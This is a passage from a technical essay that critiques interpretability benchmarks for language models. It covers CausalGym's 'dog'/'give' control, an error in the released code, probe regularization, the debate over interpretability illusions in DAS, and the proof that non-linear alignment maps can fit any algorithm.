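| Licensing | 9.11 | 4.49 | 1.78 | 4.98 |
| Garden paths | 12.54 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 1.50 |
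| Gross syntactic state | 11.48 | 2.00 | 4.15 | 1.33 |
| Long-distance dependencies | 10.43 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 4.58 |

Before the correction, DAS has almost no advantage on agreement, the textbook example for this kind of experiment. Its large lead comes from the other groups of tasks. After the correction, the probe is ahead on 19 of the 29 tasks and DAS on ten, nine of which involve garden paths or gross syntactic state.

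In several rows the probe's selectivity is higher than its score, which is possible only if its control score is negative at some sites. The clearest case is a task with sentences such as "What the young man did was", which calls for "make", and "What the young man ate was", which calls for "for". In Pythia-6.9B the probe scores 4.53 on this task and has a selectivity of 10.39. For the whole activation, the score is 5.81 and the selectivity is 12.71.

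A likely explanation is that "dog" and "give" are not neutral control words. "Give" is a verb, so it fits after "What the young man did was" just as "make" does. Suppose the control task assigns "give" to the sentences with "ate". A swap that faithfully turns a "did" sentence into an "ate" sentence then makes "give" less likely, although the control task counts a higher probability as correct. This makes the control score negative, and subtracting it raises the selectivity. The increase comes from the choice of control words, so it is not evidence of whether the method is flexible.

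The overall ranking does not depend on this task or its longer variant, which shows the same pattern. Without them, the average selectivity in the largest model would be 3.31 for the probe and 2.51 for DAS. But the two words could be better chosen, and testing several pairs of arbitrary words per task would show how much the result varies with the choice.

In models with 160 million parameters or more, replacing the whole activation has higher average selectivity than any of the seven methods (4.36 in the largest model), even though it identifies no direction. High selectivity in *CausalGym* therefore shows that a method moves the real answers much further than the arbitrary ones, but not that it has isolated the property.

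### An error in the released code

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) re-examined the benchmark in *Whose Effect Is It?* and found that its released code passes the token positions of the base and the source to the intervention in swapped order. This is harmless in the ten tasks where the positions coincide. In the other 19, the sentences can differ in length, and when they do, the swap connects the wrong tokens.

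They corrected the call and reran the benchmark at five model sizes. On the 19 tasks, the scores of the probes and the difference in means rose nearly to the score for replacing the whole activation, while PCA and k-means stayed low on most tasks. DAS, which they retrained, still scored highest on each of the 19 tasks at every size they tested. Its lead in raw score is real, though the published table exaggerates it. Results on the ten unaffected tasks support this. DAS scores above replacing the whole activation in all 90 combinations of task and model size, and the other methods do so in only 76 of 600.

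The correction also matters for selectivity. DAS leads the probe on ten tasks in the largest model. The error must affect eight of these, because their paired sentences differ in length by design, with one containing an extra comma, "who was" or "While". It probably hurts DAS least, since DAS trains through the faulty swap and can search for any direction that works from the wrong token, whereas the probe's direction is learned from correctly labeled activations and then applied in the wrong place. If so, the published selectivities understate the probe on most of the tasks where DAS still seems better, and a corrected table would show a wider gap in the probe's favor. This remains a guess, because Tanyel and Ayvaz take their comparison of selectivities from the published tables.

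That comparison divided the selectivity of DAS by that of the whole activation for each task, then took the median at each model size. The median ratio was between 0.52 and 1.70 and exceeded 1 only in the two smallest models. With raw scores, the median ratios were 2.1 to 3.1. After the benchmark's correction, then, learning a direction has no advantage over copying the whole activation in models with 70 million parameters or more.

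### What Arora and colleagues concluded

Arora and colleagues conclude from these results that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features" and that its access to the network's output during training is probably "responsible for much of its advantage". They say DAS is not considerably more selective than the probe or the difference in means, and is less selective in larger models. The control reverses the order of DAS and the other methods for most model sizes, but in the introduction they say only that it narrows the gap. The abstract omits the control and reports only that DAS outperforms the other methods.

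They then used DAS for two case studies of how information moves through a sentence in Pythia-1B, measured by the raw log odds-ratio. One task has pairs such as "No / The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", followed by "any" or "some". The other has pairs such as "My friend reported that / who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", followed by "him" or a full stop. The probe had higher selectivity than DAS on both tasks, with 4.63 to 3.32 on the first and 5.94 to 3.51 on the second.

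In the fully trained network, the effect of "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, to the auxiliary "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb "landed" in the later ones, where the network uses it to predict "any". To see how this route develops, Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of the network saved during training. After 1,000 training steps, the effect was at the beginning and the end of the sentence. It also appeared at the auxiliary at step 2,000 and at "that" at step 3,000. The other task took longer, and the effect appeared at its main verb only after step 10,000. They conclude that the network first learns to move the information directly to where it is needed and adds intermediate stops later, in distinct stages.

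DAS found an effect even at the untrained checkpoint, so the size of the effect in any single cell of such a map is not, by itself, evidence of a mechanism.

The route itself has better support. Arora and colleagues made the same maps with a probe and found that the two methods largely agree on which regions matter most in each layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map for the sentences with "any" and found that the largest effects of replacing the whole activation followed the same route. They also found that DAS still shows an effect at "No" and "The" in layers where replacing the whole activation does almost nothing. Someone reading only the DAS map would conclude that the network still uses the word at that position, when the information has already moved to other positions.

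### Later studies of the same sentences

Two later studies of filler–gap dependencies, as in "I know what the uncle grabbed", used the benchmark's metric and its one-dimensional DAS. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether Pythia models process seven such constructions the same way. They chose DAS partly because it had performed best in *CausalGym*. They trained a direction on some constructions and tested it on others, where a high score would indicate a shared mechanism.

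The two controls are real tasks. One is subject–verb agreement, which spans a similar distance in the sentence but involves no gap. The other compares verbs that take no object, such as "ran", with verbs that take one, such as "liked". Its answers (a full stop or "him") are the same as those of some filler–gap sentences. In the single-clause sentences, directions trained on filler–gap sentences worked significantly better on other filler–gap constructions than on either control, at every position.

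This rules out a direction that has the same effect on any pair of sentences, but it is a weaker check on the flexibility of DAS than arbitrary answers would be. In the control with verbs, the words before the verb do not differ meaningfully between the two sentences. A direction that detects whether a word such as "what" is present therefore has almost no difference to transfer at those positions, and the control score is low whether or not the network normally uses that direction. Success across constructions is better evidence, because their answers vary (a full stop, a question mark or "was" against "him", "it" or a noun phrase) and a direction that only favored one particular word would not work for all of them. But it also does not show how far DAS could have made the same distinction produce "dog" and "give".

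Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used the method to find when a representation of filler–gap dependencies emerges during training. Their model was a small GPT-2 trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They took thresholds from the results on Pythia, treating a score of 3 to 6 as an emerging or moderate mechanism, as in Pythia-14M, and a score above 8 as a strong one, as in Pythia-6.9B. For questions such as "What did the student read", the score rose from about 0.8 after a million tokens to 10.6 after 100 million, passing 8 at around 50 million. They conclude that the model needs far more language than a child does, since children show sensitivity to these constructions before the age of two.

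The thresholds match the DAS scores of 3.94 and 9.95, which are a weak basis for them. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS could also reach at least 7.47 of the 9.95 for "dog" and "give", so a score of 8 need not indicate a strong mechanism. Pythia-14M scores 7.89 on one task where its accuracy is exactly at chance. *CausalGym* also averages scores over layers, while Desai and Nair use the highest-scoring layer, which makes any given threshold easier to pass.

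The rise from 0.8 to 10.6 does show that the effect depends on training. The comparisons between constructions don't need the thresholds, but the estimate of when a "strong" mechanism appears during training relies on them. A control run with arbitrary answers at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise reflects knowledge of filler–gap dependencies and how much reflects the network becoming easier for DAS to steer.

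## Why the control does not test every method equally

Of the seven methods in *CausalGym*, only DAS uses the answer words to find its direction. Replacing "is" and "are" with "dog" and "give" therefore gives DAS something new to learn but barely tests the other six.

### The same direction in both experiments

Arora and colleagues' dataset stores the class of a sentence and its expected next word in separate fields, and the control changes only the next word.

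A linear probe, the difference in means and LDA all learn from activations and classes, so they find the same direction in both experiments, apart from small variations in the probe's training. PCA and k-means use only the activations, and the random method uses neither. Even exchanging the names of the two classes would make no difference, because it turns a into −a, and the direction appears twice in the swap formula, so the minus signs cancel.

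For these six methods, then, the edited activation is identical in both experiments, and so is the probability the network gives to every word in its vocabulary after the swap. The experiments differ only in which two of those probabilities the score compares. DAS, in contrast, trains a second direction for "dog" and "give". If R(a) is the score of a swap along a on the real answers and C(a) is its score on the arbitrary ones, selectivity at one layer and region is

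- R(a) − C(a) for the six other methods;
- R(a) − C(a′) for DAS, where a′ is the direction it trained on "dog" and "give".

The first formula describes a direction and the second describes a training procedure. One could also compute R(a) − C(a) for DAS by keeping the direction trained on "is" and "are" and measuring its effect on "dog" and "give", but Arora and colleagues do not report that number.

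The control also cannot detect a probe that memorizes. If we scored the probes by classification accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang did, every probe would be exactly as accurate on the control as on the real task, because only the names of the classes have changed. Its selectivity would be zero however flexible it was. Hewitt and Liang's random labels require a probe to learn thousands of arbitrary facts about words, but renaming the classes "dog" and "give" requires it to learn nothing new. A probe that had memorized which of the training nouns are plural would pass. The control instead measures how much DAS gains from training on the network's output.

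### Control scores below zero

If the six fixed directions had no effect on the balance between "dog" and "give", their control scores would be zero and selectivity would equal the raw score. In Pythia-1B, however, the probe's selectivity (4.24) is higher than its raw score (3.66), so some of its control scores must be negative.

Replacing the whole activation shows the same effect, although it involves no training and no choice of direction. The table gives the results of this method on five tasks in Pythia-1B. The last column is derived from the other two.

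| Sentence pair | Score | Selectivity | Score minus selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the young man did / ate was | 6.04 | 12.31 | −6.27 |
| The guard / guards behind the managers | 4.91 | 6.27 | −1.36 |
| No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| I know that / what the uncle grabbed | 3.70 | 2.55 | 1.15 |
| While the / The lawyers lost the plans | 6.17 | 3.90 | 2.27 |

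The last column only approximates the control score, because the two published numbers can come from different regions. In the first row, though, the real score averages at most 6.04 at the regions that selectivity picks, so the control score there must average −6.27 or less. The swap therefore moves the odds between "dog" and "give" by a factor of more than 500 in the wrong direction for the control.

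A flexible method cannot be the cause, since this swap has no flexibility. In the last layer, at the last word, replacing the whole activation makes the network predict exactly what it would predict for the source sentence. Write B(x) for the network's ordinary preference for "give" over "dog" after sentence x, that is, ln p(give | x) − ln p(dog | x). Putting a perfect swap into the formula for the log odds-ratio and averaging over both directions of each pair gives

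control score = average B over sentences assigned "give" − average B over sentences assigned "dog"

This score depends on which sentences happen to suit which word, and it is zero only if the two words are equally neutral in both classes. "Give" suits the sentences with "did", while the sentences with "ate" need something edible, so even a noun like "dog" fits them better than "give". The large negative score therefore suggests that the control assigned each word to the class it fits less well.

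The paper states the assignment only for the gender task, where "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". In the instructions published with their code, Arora and colleagues call the option that runs the control "dog-give" but don't list which class gets which word. "Give" is the verb form for plural subjects, so a swap from "guard" to "guards" should favor it. The negative score in the second row therefore suggests that the singular sentences were assigned "give". If so, the code doesn't always assign "dog" to the class the paper lists first, since the paper lists both "he" and "is" first. Alternatively, the network's preference between the two words may depend on something other than agreement.

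The assignment matters because exchanging the two words exactly reverses the sign of a fixed swap's control score. The exchange switches y_b and y_s in the log odds-ratio, which inverts the fraction. On the sentences with "did" and "ate", the whole activation has a published selectivity of 12.31, the best in the table. The other assignment, which was equally likely, would give it a control score of about +6.3 and a selectivity near zero, among the worst in the table.

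An easy remedy is to run both assignments and average the two control scores at each site. For the six fixed methods, this average is zero by construction, so selectivity would equal the raw score. Only DAS, which would train a new direction for each assignment, could still lose points to the control. If DAS's selectivity stayed at the published values, the probe would lead in five of the nine models instead of six, and its lead in Pythia-1B would shrink from 0.90 to 0.32. The change would remove a chance effect of vocabulary from the probe's score. In Pythia-1B, the probe's selectivity exceeds its raw score by 16.8 points, summed over 29 tasks. The two tasks with "did" and "ate" contribute 9.7 of those points, and the three on subject–verb agreement contribute 5.0.

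### Subtracting scores of different sizes

In Pythia-1B, the DAS score of 10.74 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 46,000, and the probe's 3.66 to a factor of about 39. A difference between two scores near 10.74 may not mean the same as an equal difference between two scores near 3.66. Shifting the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 adds as much to the score as shifting them from 10,000:1 to 30,000:1, but only the first shift changes much about what the network is likely to output.

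An alternative is to divide each method's selectivity by its score, which gives the share of the score it keeps. DAS keeps 47% in Pythia-14M and 25% in Pythia-6.9B, while the probe keeps more than 100% in every model. By this measure DAS is behind the probe at all nine sizes, including the three smallest, where subtraction puts DAS first. But the ratio can be absurdly large when the score is near zero. A random direction in Pythia-14M has a score of 0.03 and a selectivity of 0.08, so it keeps 267%.

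The deeper problem is that both calculations treat the control score as the part of DAS's real score that comes from its flexibility and so shouldn't count. That would be right if flexibility added a fixed amount to whatever the network's mechanism contributed, but a simplified model suggests that it doesn't.

Suppose that the source activation always differs from the base activation by the same vector d, and that the later layers respond linearly, so that a step v changes the real log odds by g·v. The vector g describes how sensitive the real answers are to each direction. Replacing the whole activation takes the step d and has the effect g·d. A swap along a unit vector a takes the step (d·a)a, so its effect is

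(d·a)(g·a)

DAS searches for the a that maximizes this product. The best a bisects the angle between d and g, and its effect is (|d||g| + d·g)/2. The difference in means is d itself, and swapping along it has the same effect as replacing the whole activation.

In two dimensions, let d = (10, 0) and g = (0.28, 0.96). The sensitivity of the arbitrary answers is g′ = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to d, so these answers are neutral between the two classes.

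| Swap | Direction for the real answers | Real score | Control score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | none | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| DAS | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

DAS has more than twice the effect of the whole activation because it shifts the direction of its step towards the second coordinate. The sentences never differ in that coordinate, but the output is very sensitive to it. The low selectivity therefore seems justified in this case.

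Now let g = (1, 0), so that the output responds to the same direction in which the sentences differ. DAS and the difference in means both find (1, 0) and score 10. DAS can still score 5 on the control by training a different direction for "dog" and "give". Its selectivity is therefore 5, while that of the difference in means is 10, even though both methods find the same correct direction.

If the arbitrary answers are neutral and as easy to move as the real ones (|g′| = |g|), the selectivity of DAS in this model is half the effect of replacing the whole activation. DAS cannot score higher, whatever direction it finds on the real task, so a low value is not evidence against that direction.

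The benchmark's results roughly fit this crude model. The cleanest comparison uses the ten tasks that change a single short word ("No" for "The" or "what" for "that"), because the two sentences have the same length and the position error in the released code should not affect them. Averaged over these tasks in Pythia-1B, replacing the whole activation scores 4.28, the probe 4.28 and the difference in means 4.26. DAS has a selectivity of 2.22, close to half of 4.28. In Pythia-6.9B its selectivity is only 1.33, while replacing the whole activation scores 4.29, so the halving is at best a rough guide.

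Such departures could arise partly because some pairs of words are easier to push apart than others. A transformer scores each next word by multiplying the final activation with that word's output vector, so the log odds between two words depend on the difference between their vectors. "Ever" and "never" plausibly have more similar vectors than "dog" and "give". If they do, DAS can separate the arbitrary pair more easily than the real one, and subtracting the control result takes away too much. This would be simple to measure, since the output vectors are part of the network's weights.

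### Outdoing the whole activation

Across all 29 tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS scores 10.74 by changing one dimension out of 2,048, while replacing all of them scores 4.23. DAS is the more expressive of the two in terms of the mappings it can produce, because full replacement has nothing to adjust and can only copy the source. Arora and colleagues describe full replacement as "significantly more expressive" than any of the seven methods, which is true in the sense that it changes more dimensions.

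At the last word in the last layer, the full replacement gives the same predictions as the source sentence. A higher score at that site means that the network gives the source's answer higher odds than it does when run on the source sentence itself. On the ten tasks with a single short word, DAS scores 10.31 and the full replacement scores 4.28, which is a factor of about 400 in the odds. A direction that carried only what the network normally carries should not overshoot by that much.

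In the simplified model, the ratio between the best one-dimensional swap and the full replacement depends only on the angle between d, the direction in which the sentences differ, and g, the direction to which the output is sensitive. A ratio of 2.5 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a paper on learning interventions from descriptions of behavior, cites evidence of a similar separation. It reports that directions for detecting a property and directions for steering by it are close to perpendicular, and that the best methods for detecting are not the best for steering.

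The source activation may also contain components that weaken the response, and a swap that copied the main component without them would legitimately have a larger effect than copying everything. Overshooting therefore does not prove that the swap works through an artificial route. Still, the comparison with the full replacement is in one respect a better check than the control, because it applies to the direction DAS proposes for the real task and requires no arbitrary words.

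### Choosing the probe's penalty by its causal effect

The distinction between DAS, which trains on the network's output, and the probe, which does not, is also less clear than it seems, because Arora and colleagues tuned the probe's penalty on the effect of its swaps. They searched for the penalty on the three smallest models and extrapolated to the rest, for which they tried two penalties a factor of ten apart.

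The search made a difference. Without a penalty, the best probe scored 0.85, 1.77 and 1.72 on the development data for the three models. The difference in means, which has no settings to tune, scored 1.04, 1.80 and 2.12 on the test data. An untuned probe would probably have come third, behind the difference in means.

Strong penalties also make the probe more like that subtraction. Let xᵢ be the activations and let tᵢ be 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The probe minimizes

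Σ ln(1 + exp(−tᵢ(a·xᵢ + c))) + (λ/2)|a|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to a is zero, which gives

λa = Σ tᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of example i. The weights are thus a sum of the activations, with plural ones added and singular ones subtracted, and with more influence for the examples the probe gets wrong or finds difficult. If λ is very large, a has to be very small. The probe then hardly distinguishes the examples, and with equally large classes every qᵢ is close to 1/2. All activations now count equally, and with 200 in each class the equation becomes

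λa ≈ 100 (average plural activation − average singular activation)

This is the difference in means, up to its length. The results for larger models show the approach.

| Pythia model | Probe, weaker penalty | Probe, stronger penalty | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.13 | 2.60 | 2.23 |
| 410M | 3.64 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| 1B | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.17 |
| 1.4B | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| 2.8B | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.19 |
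| 6.9B | 3.42 | 3.08 | 2.91 |

In five of the six models, the stronger penalty moves the score towards that of the difference in means. (For Pythia-410M, the summary table takes the raw score from one probe and the selectivity from the other, because each is the better of its two values.)

Arora and colleagues leave open why the penalty increases the causal effect, and note that Hewitt and Liang found it also increases selectivity in probing. The derivation suggests that the penalty increases the effect by favoring directions with a wide gap between the classes. A swap moves the activation by d·a, the distance between source and base along the direction. An unpenalized probe can separate the classes along a direction in which they differ consistently but only slightly, and a swap along it barely moves the activation. This explanation agrees with what Emneby and colleagues found for least-squares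 and ridge probes.

Choosing among a handful of penalties lets the probe fit the model's output far less than DAS can by adjusting thousands of numbers, so the tuning cannot explain why the probe does so well on selectivity. But the result describes a probe selected for steering, rather than probes as researchers ordinarily train them. The control doesn't correct for this selection, because Arora and colleagues tuned the penalty on the real answers and did not repeat the search for "dog" and "give".

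### The question the control was built for

The control suits the question Arora and colleagues introduce it to answer: "How much of the causal effect found by DAS is due to its expressivity?" It barely affects the other six methods, but they are not trained on the output, so there is no such training to correct for. If the control lowered their scores too, the comparison would be less clear.

The control result is convincing evidence that a high raw DAS score cannot be credited to the network's own mechanism, because DAS can make a grammatical distinction produce two unrelated words almost as effectively as the right ones. None of the objections to subtracting the control score changes this conclusion, which depends only on the size of that score.

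The selectivity column is misleading as a ranking because only the DAS score includes a penalty for what the method could have done. In some tasks, the choice of words also raises the other methods' scores.

### Reassigning words to classes at random

A control that tests all the methods has to change the classes as well as the answers. For the agreement tasks, it could work as follows:

1. List the nouns that can fill the subject slot, counting "guard" and "guards" separately.
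2. Divide them at random into two classes, each with as many singular as plural nouns.
3. Assign "is" to one class and "are" to the other, and build pairs whose base and source come from different classes.
4. Retrain every method on these pairs, then test it on new sentences with the same nouns.

Balancing singular and plural nouns ensures that the classes are unrelated to grammatical number. Keeping "is" and "are" avoids the question of whether "dog" and "give" are neutral. With the existing control, this makes four conditions.

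| | Real answers | "Dog" and "give" |
|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical classes** | the real task | the *CausalGym* control |
| **Random classes** | can the method use an arbitrary list of words? | can it do so with arbitrary answers too? |

Each method would need two scores on the random classes. Classification accuracy would show whether the direction can separate the arbitrary lists, which is Hewitt and Liang's test. The log odds-ratio would show whether swapping along the direction changes the output. A probe might well get high accuracy and a log odds-ratio near zero, because it can memorize the lists but isn't trained to find a direction that affects the verb. DAS might score high on both. Either result would be informative, whereas the present control cannot change the probe's direction.

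Memorizing would be easy at the subject. Pythia processes text from left to right, so the activation at "guard" in "The guard behind the managers" depends only on "The guard" and is the same in every sentence that starts that way. The probe therefore has only one point per noun to separate. SyntaxGym's tests have fewer than 50 items each, which should mean fewer than 100 nouns in the slot, and even the smallest Pythia model has 128 dimensions. With at least as many dimensions as points, a linear rule can normally divide the points in any way. The control would be more demanding at later words, where the activation also depends on other parts of the sentence.

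The control would work best together with a test on nouns that do not occur in the training data. The benchmark excludes test sentences that occur in the training data, but the same words can appear in both sets. If a direction learned from "guard" and "author" also works for "farmer" and "senator", its success cannot come from a memorized list of nouns.

Judging by the examples in the paper, nine of the 29 tasks have a slot that many words could fill: the one with names, the six on whether a noun is singular or plural, and two that contrast verbs such as "slept" and "shot". Most of the others offer a choice of two words, such as "No" and "The", so the random classes would have to depend on a different slot, such as the noun after "No".

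Nobody appears to have published this control for interchange interventions. Elazar and colleagues came closest when they gave each word a random tag and deleted the directions in BERT that predicted it, but their method removes information, whereas interchange interventions swap it. In a different field, *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how AI agents use the outcomes of earlier actions, runs both kinds of control separately. One renames the labels throughout, much as "dog" and "give" rename the answers. The other shuffles the training labels within each of 192 blocks, which breaks the link between labels and outcomes. In all five shuffled runs, the main effect changed sign.

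## Whether a method finds structure or creates it

Even a control with random classes would show only how much a method can achieve through its flexibility, not whether a successful swap follows the network's own route from input to output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that successful swaps often don't follow that route. A swap along a trained direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, making the network behave as if a property had changed.

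### One direction made of two unrelated parts

The invented network with entries h₁, h₂ and h₃ has the same weights as the toy example from Makelov and colleagues. It takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, and h₂ dormant because it is zero for every input.

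Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. A swap along (0, 0, 1) changes the output to 5, and so does a swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which gives the activation (3, 2, 1). The second swap uses the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected entry to change the dormant entry, which then changes the output. Swapping either entry alone would leave the output unchanged.

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. This step discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values, some of which still distinguish one input from another. The matrix can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that later layers read. A single direction in the hidden values can therefore combine a part that distinguishes inputs with a part that affects later layers. For this reason,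 Makelov and colleagues expect almost any MLP between two components that communicate to contain a direction that changes the model's output when patched, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

They tested this on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences where one of two people gives the other something. For example, it should continue "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

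Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden values of that MLP and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. Base and source differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful swap made "John" the more likely name in the network's output. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and swapped along what was left. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads.

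| What the swap replaces | Loss of the right name's lead in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

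A loss of 100% would mean that neither name leads. In the MLP, replacing the activation along the DAS direction removes almost half of the lead, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increases it. Most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. In the residual stream, DAS seems to have found the real signal. The direction it finds there hardly depends on the disconnected part, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

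The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so DAS had not simply memorized its training examples. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the swap's success did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. This random-network control is more informative here than randomizing the whole network, because it changes only one component and leaves the trained layers above in place.

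### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard the dormant directions as facts about how networks distribute information, which a good method should discover.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part would also discredit (0, 0, 1), the direction that everyone accepts in the toy network. This direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the swap has only a fifth of its original effect.

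That result depends on the length of the remainder. The swap formula needs a vector of length one, but the remainder has a squared length of 0.2, which shrinks the step to a fifth of its correct size. When scaled to length one, the same direction gives an output of exactly 5. Scaling therefore makes the loss smaller, not larger as claimed in a footnote in the reply. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps with unit vectors, so (0, 0, 1) passes their test after all.

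Unfortunately, the suspect direction does too. The toy network's output is a single number that depends on the activation only through (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point that way, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network this small. It can distinguish such directions in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers, and there it gave opposite results for the MLP and the residual stream.

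The reply is more convincing about what a disconnected part means. Activations vary along many directions that have no effect on later layers, so a direction that accurately tracks this variation will usually have a disconnected part. Having such a part is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it may be suspicious if removing that part eliminates most of the effect.

Both sides also agree that the toy network has no uniquely correct description. If we rotate its hidden layer, the suspect direction takes over the role of h₃. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues don't extend this point to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's values with the residual stream. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, and that a one-dimensional swap would separate them.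 The results with random matrices are evidence against this, since it would be odd to say that an untrained MLP contains signals about the order of names.

Wu and colleagues further object that flipping 4.2% of the answers, in a network that gets 91.6% right, is a failure to find anything. That is fair by IIA but less clear by the log odds-ratio. The right name leads by about 3.5 on average, so losing 46.7% of that would give a score of roughly 1.6, which a researcher using *CausalGym*'s measure could easily take for a modest success. The low accuracy is also specific to this task. When Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the swaps did change the answer, and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part.

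### Whether new answer words would reveal a dormant pathway

The control with "dog" and "give" would probably lower the selectivity of DAS in the layer 8 MLP. The disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders regardless of which words are the answers, and DAS could pair it with a dormant part that favors the new words. But DAS could presumably do the same in the residual stream, where the direction it finds for the real names seems sound.

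In the toy network, swaps along (0, 0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71, 0) both change the output from 1 to 5, so the two directions have the same score on the real task. The control score is also the same for both, because it comes from a separate direction that DAS trains on the new answers. The two directions therefore have identical selectivity, even though only one of them uses h₃.

Keeping the original direction and measuring its effect on "dog" and "give" would not help either. A dormant part that DAS selected for shifting the odds between "Mary" and "John" would not be expected to affect two unrelated words, so the direction would pass with a control score near zero.

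Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything that reaches a token's later layers must pass through it. This avoids the MLP problem, but other versions of the problem can still occur. *CausalGym* swaps residual-stream activations, and DAS still steered its networks towards "dog" and "give". A direction can supply the difference between two inputs without being completely disconnected, as long as the network makes little use of it for the answer in question.

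### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

DAS can use only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, meaning any function that translates activations into the variables of a hypothesized algorithm, provided that the translation can be reversed after the swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions, some alignment map makes the network's output match the algorithm's prediction after every interchange intervention. With no limit on the alignment map, passing this test is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

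The conditions are:

- **Countable inputs.** One could in principle number all the possible inputs, as with sentences built from a fixed vocabulary.
- **Activations that preserve the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation would make the network give each possible answer.
- **Compatible ordering.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
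- **A network that solves the task.** Without interventions, it gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability one, if we ignore numerical rounding. Pimentel, a co-author, used the same assumption in 2020 to argue that activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. Suppose the map translates each activation into two coordinates, each of which alone identifies the entire input. For example, "The author" becomes (1, 1), "The authors" becomes (2, 2), and "The guard" becomes (3, 3). Such a code exists because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. The first coordinate is supposed to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. Swapping it from "The authors" into "The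 author" gives (2, 1).

No sentence produces (2, 1), so nothing yet determines which activation it should translate back into. But the pair identifies both base and source, so we can work out that the algorithm predicts "are". The map can therefore send (2, 1) to any unused activation from which the network outputs "are". The third condition guarantees that one exists, and there are uncountably many because small changes to an activation don't change the answer. The same works for every other pair.

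An absurd algorithm that stored the first letter of the noun would be no harder to fit. It would predict different outputs after a swap, and the map would send (2, 1) somewhere else. In both cases the alignment map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the answer that the map has already determined.

### Training flexible maps on random networks

Gradient descent may fail to find such a map even when one is proven to exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps. They used three kinds: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the linear kind used by DAS, and a non-linear kind built from a reversible neural network (RevNet), whose input can be recovered exactly from its output.

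They first repeated the experiment by Geiger and colleagues in which a small multilayer perceptron judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. With linear maps, the IIA for computing the two equalities separately dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network stores them earlier. With the RevNet, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stores them. On a perceptron with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

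In a related experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained a network to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)" in that form, with the two bracketed terms as intermediate values in its second layer. They then tested this algorithm against the equivalent "q and (p or r)". Linear maps applied to the second layer had an IIA of about 100% for the algorithm in the network and 75% for the other. The RevNet fitted both almost perfectly. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, linear maps again fitted the right one better, and the RevNet again fitted both. This is the paper's most direct evidence, because a flexible map scored almost perfectly on an algorithm that the network had not been trained to use.

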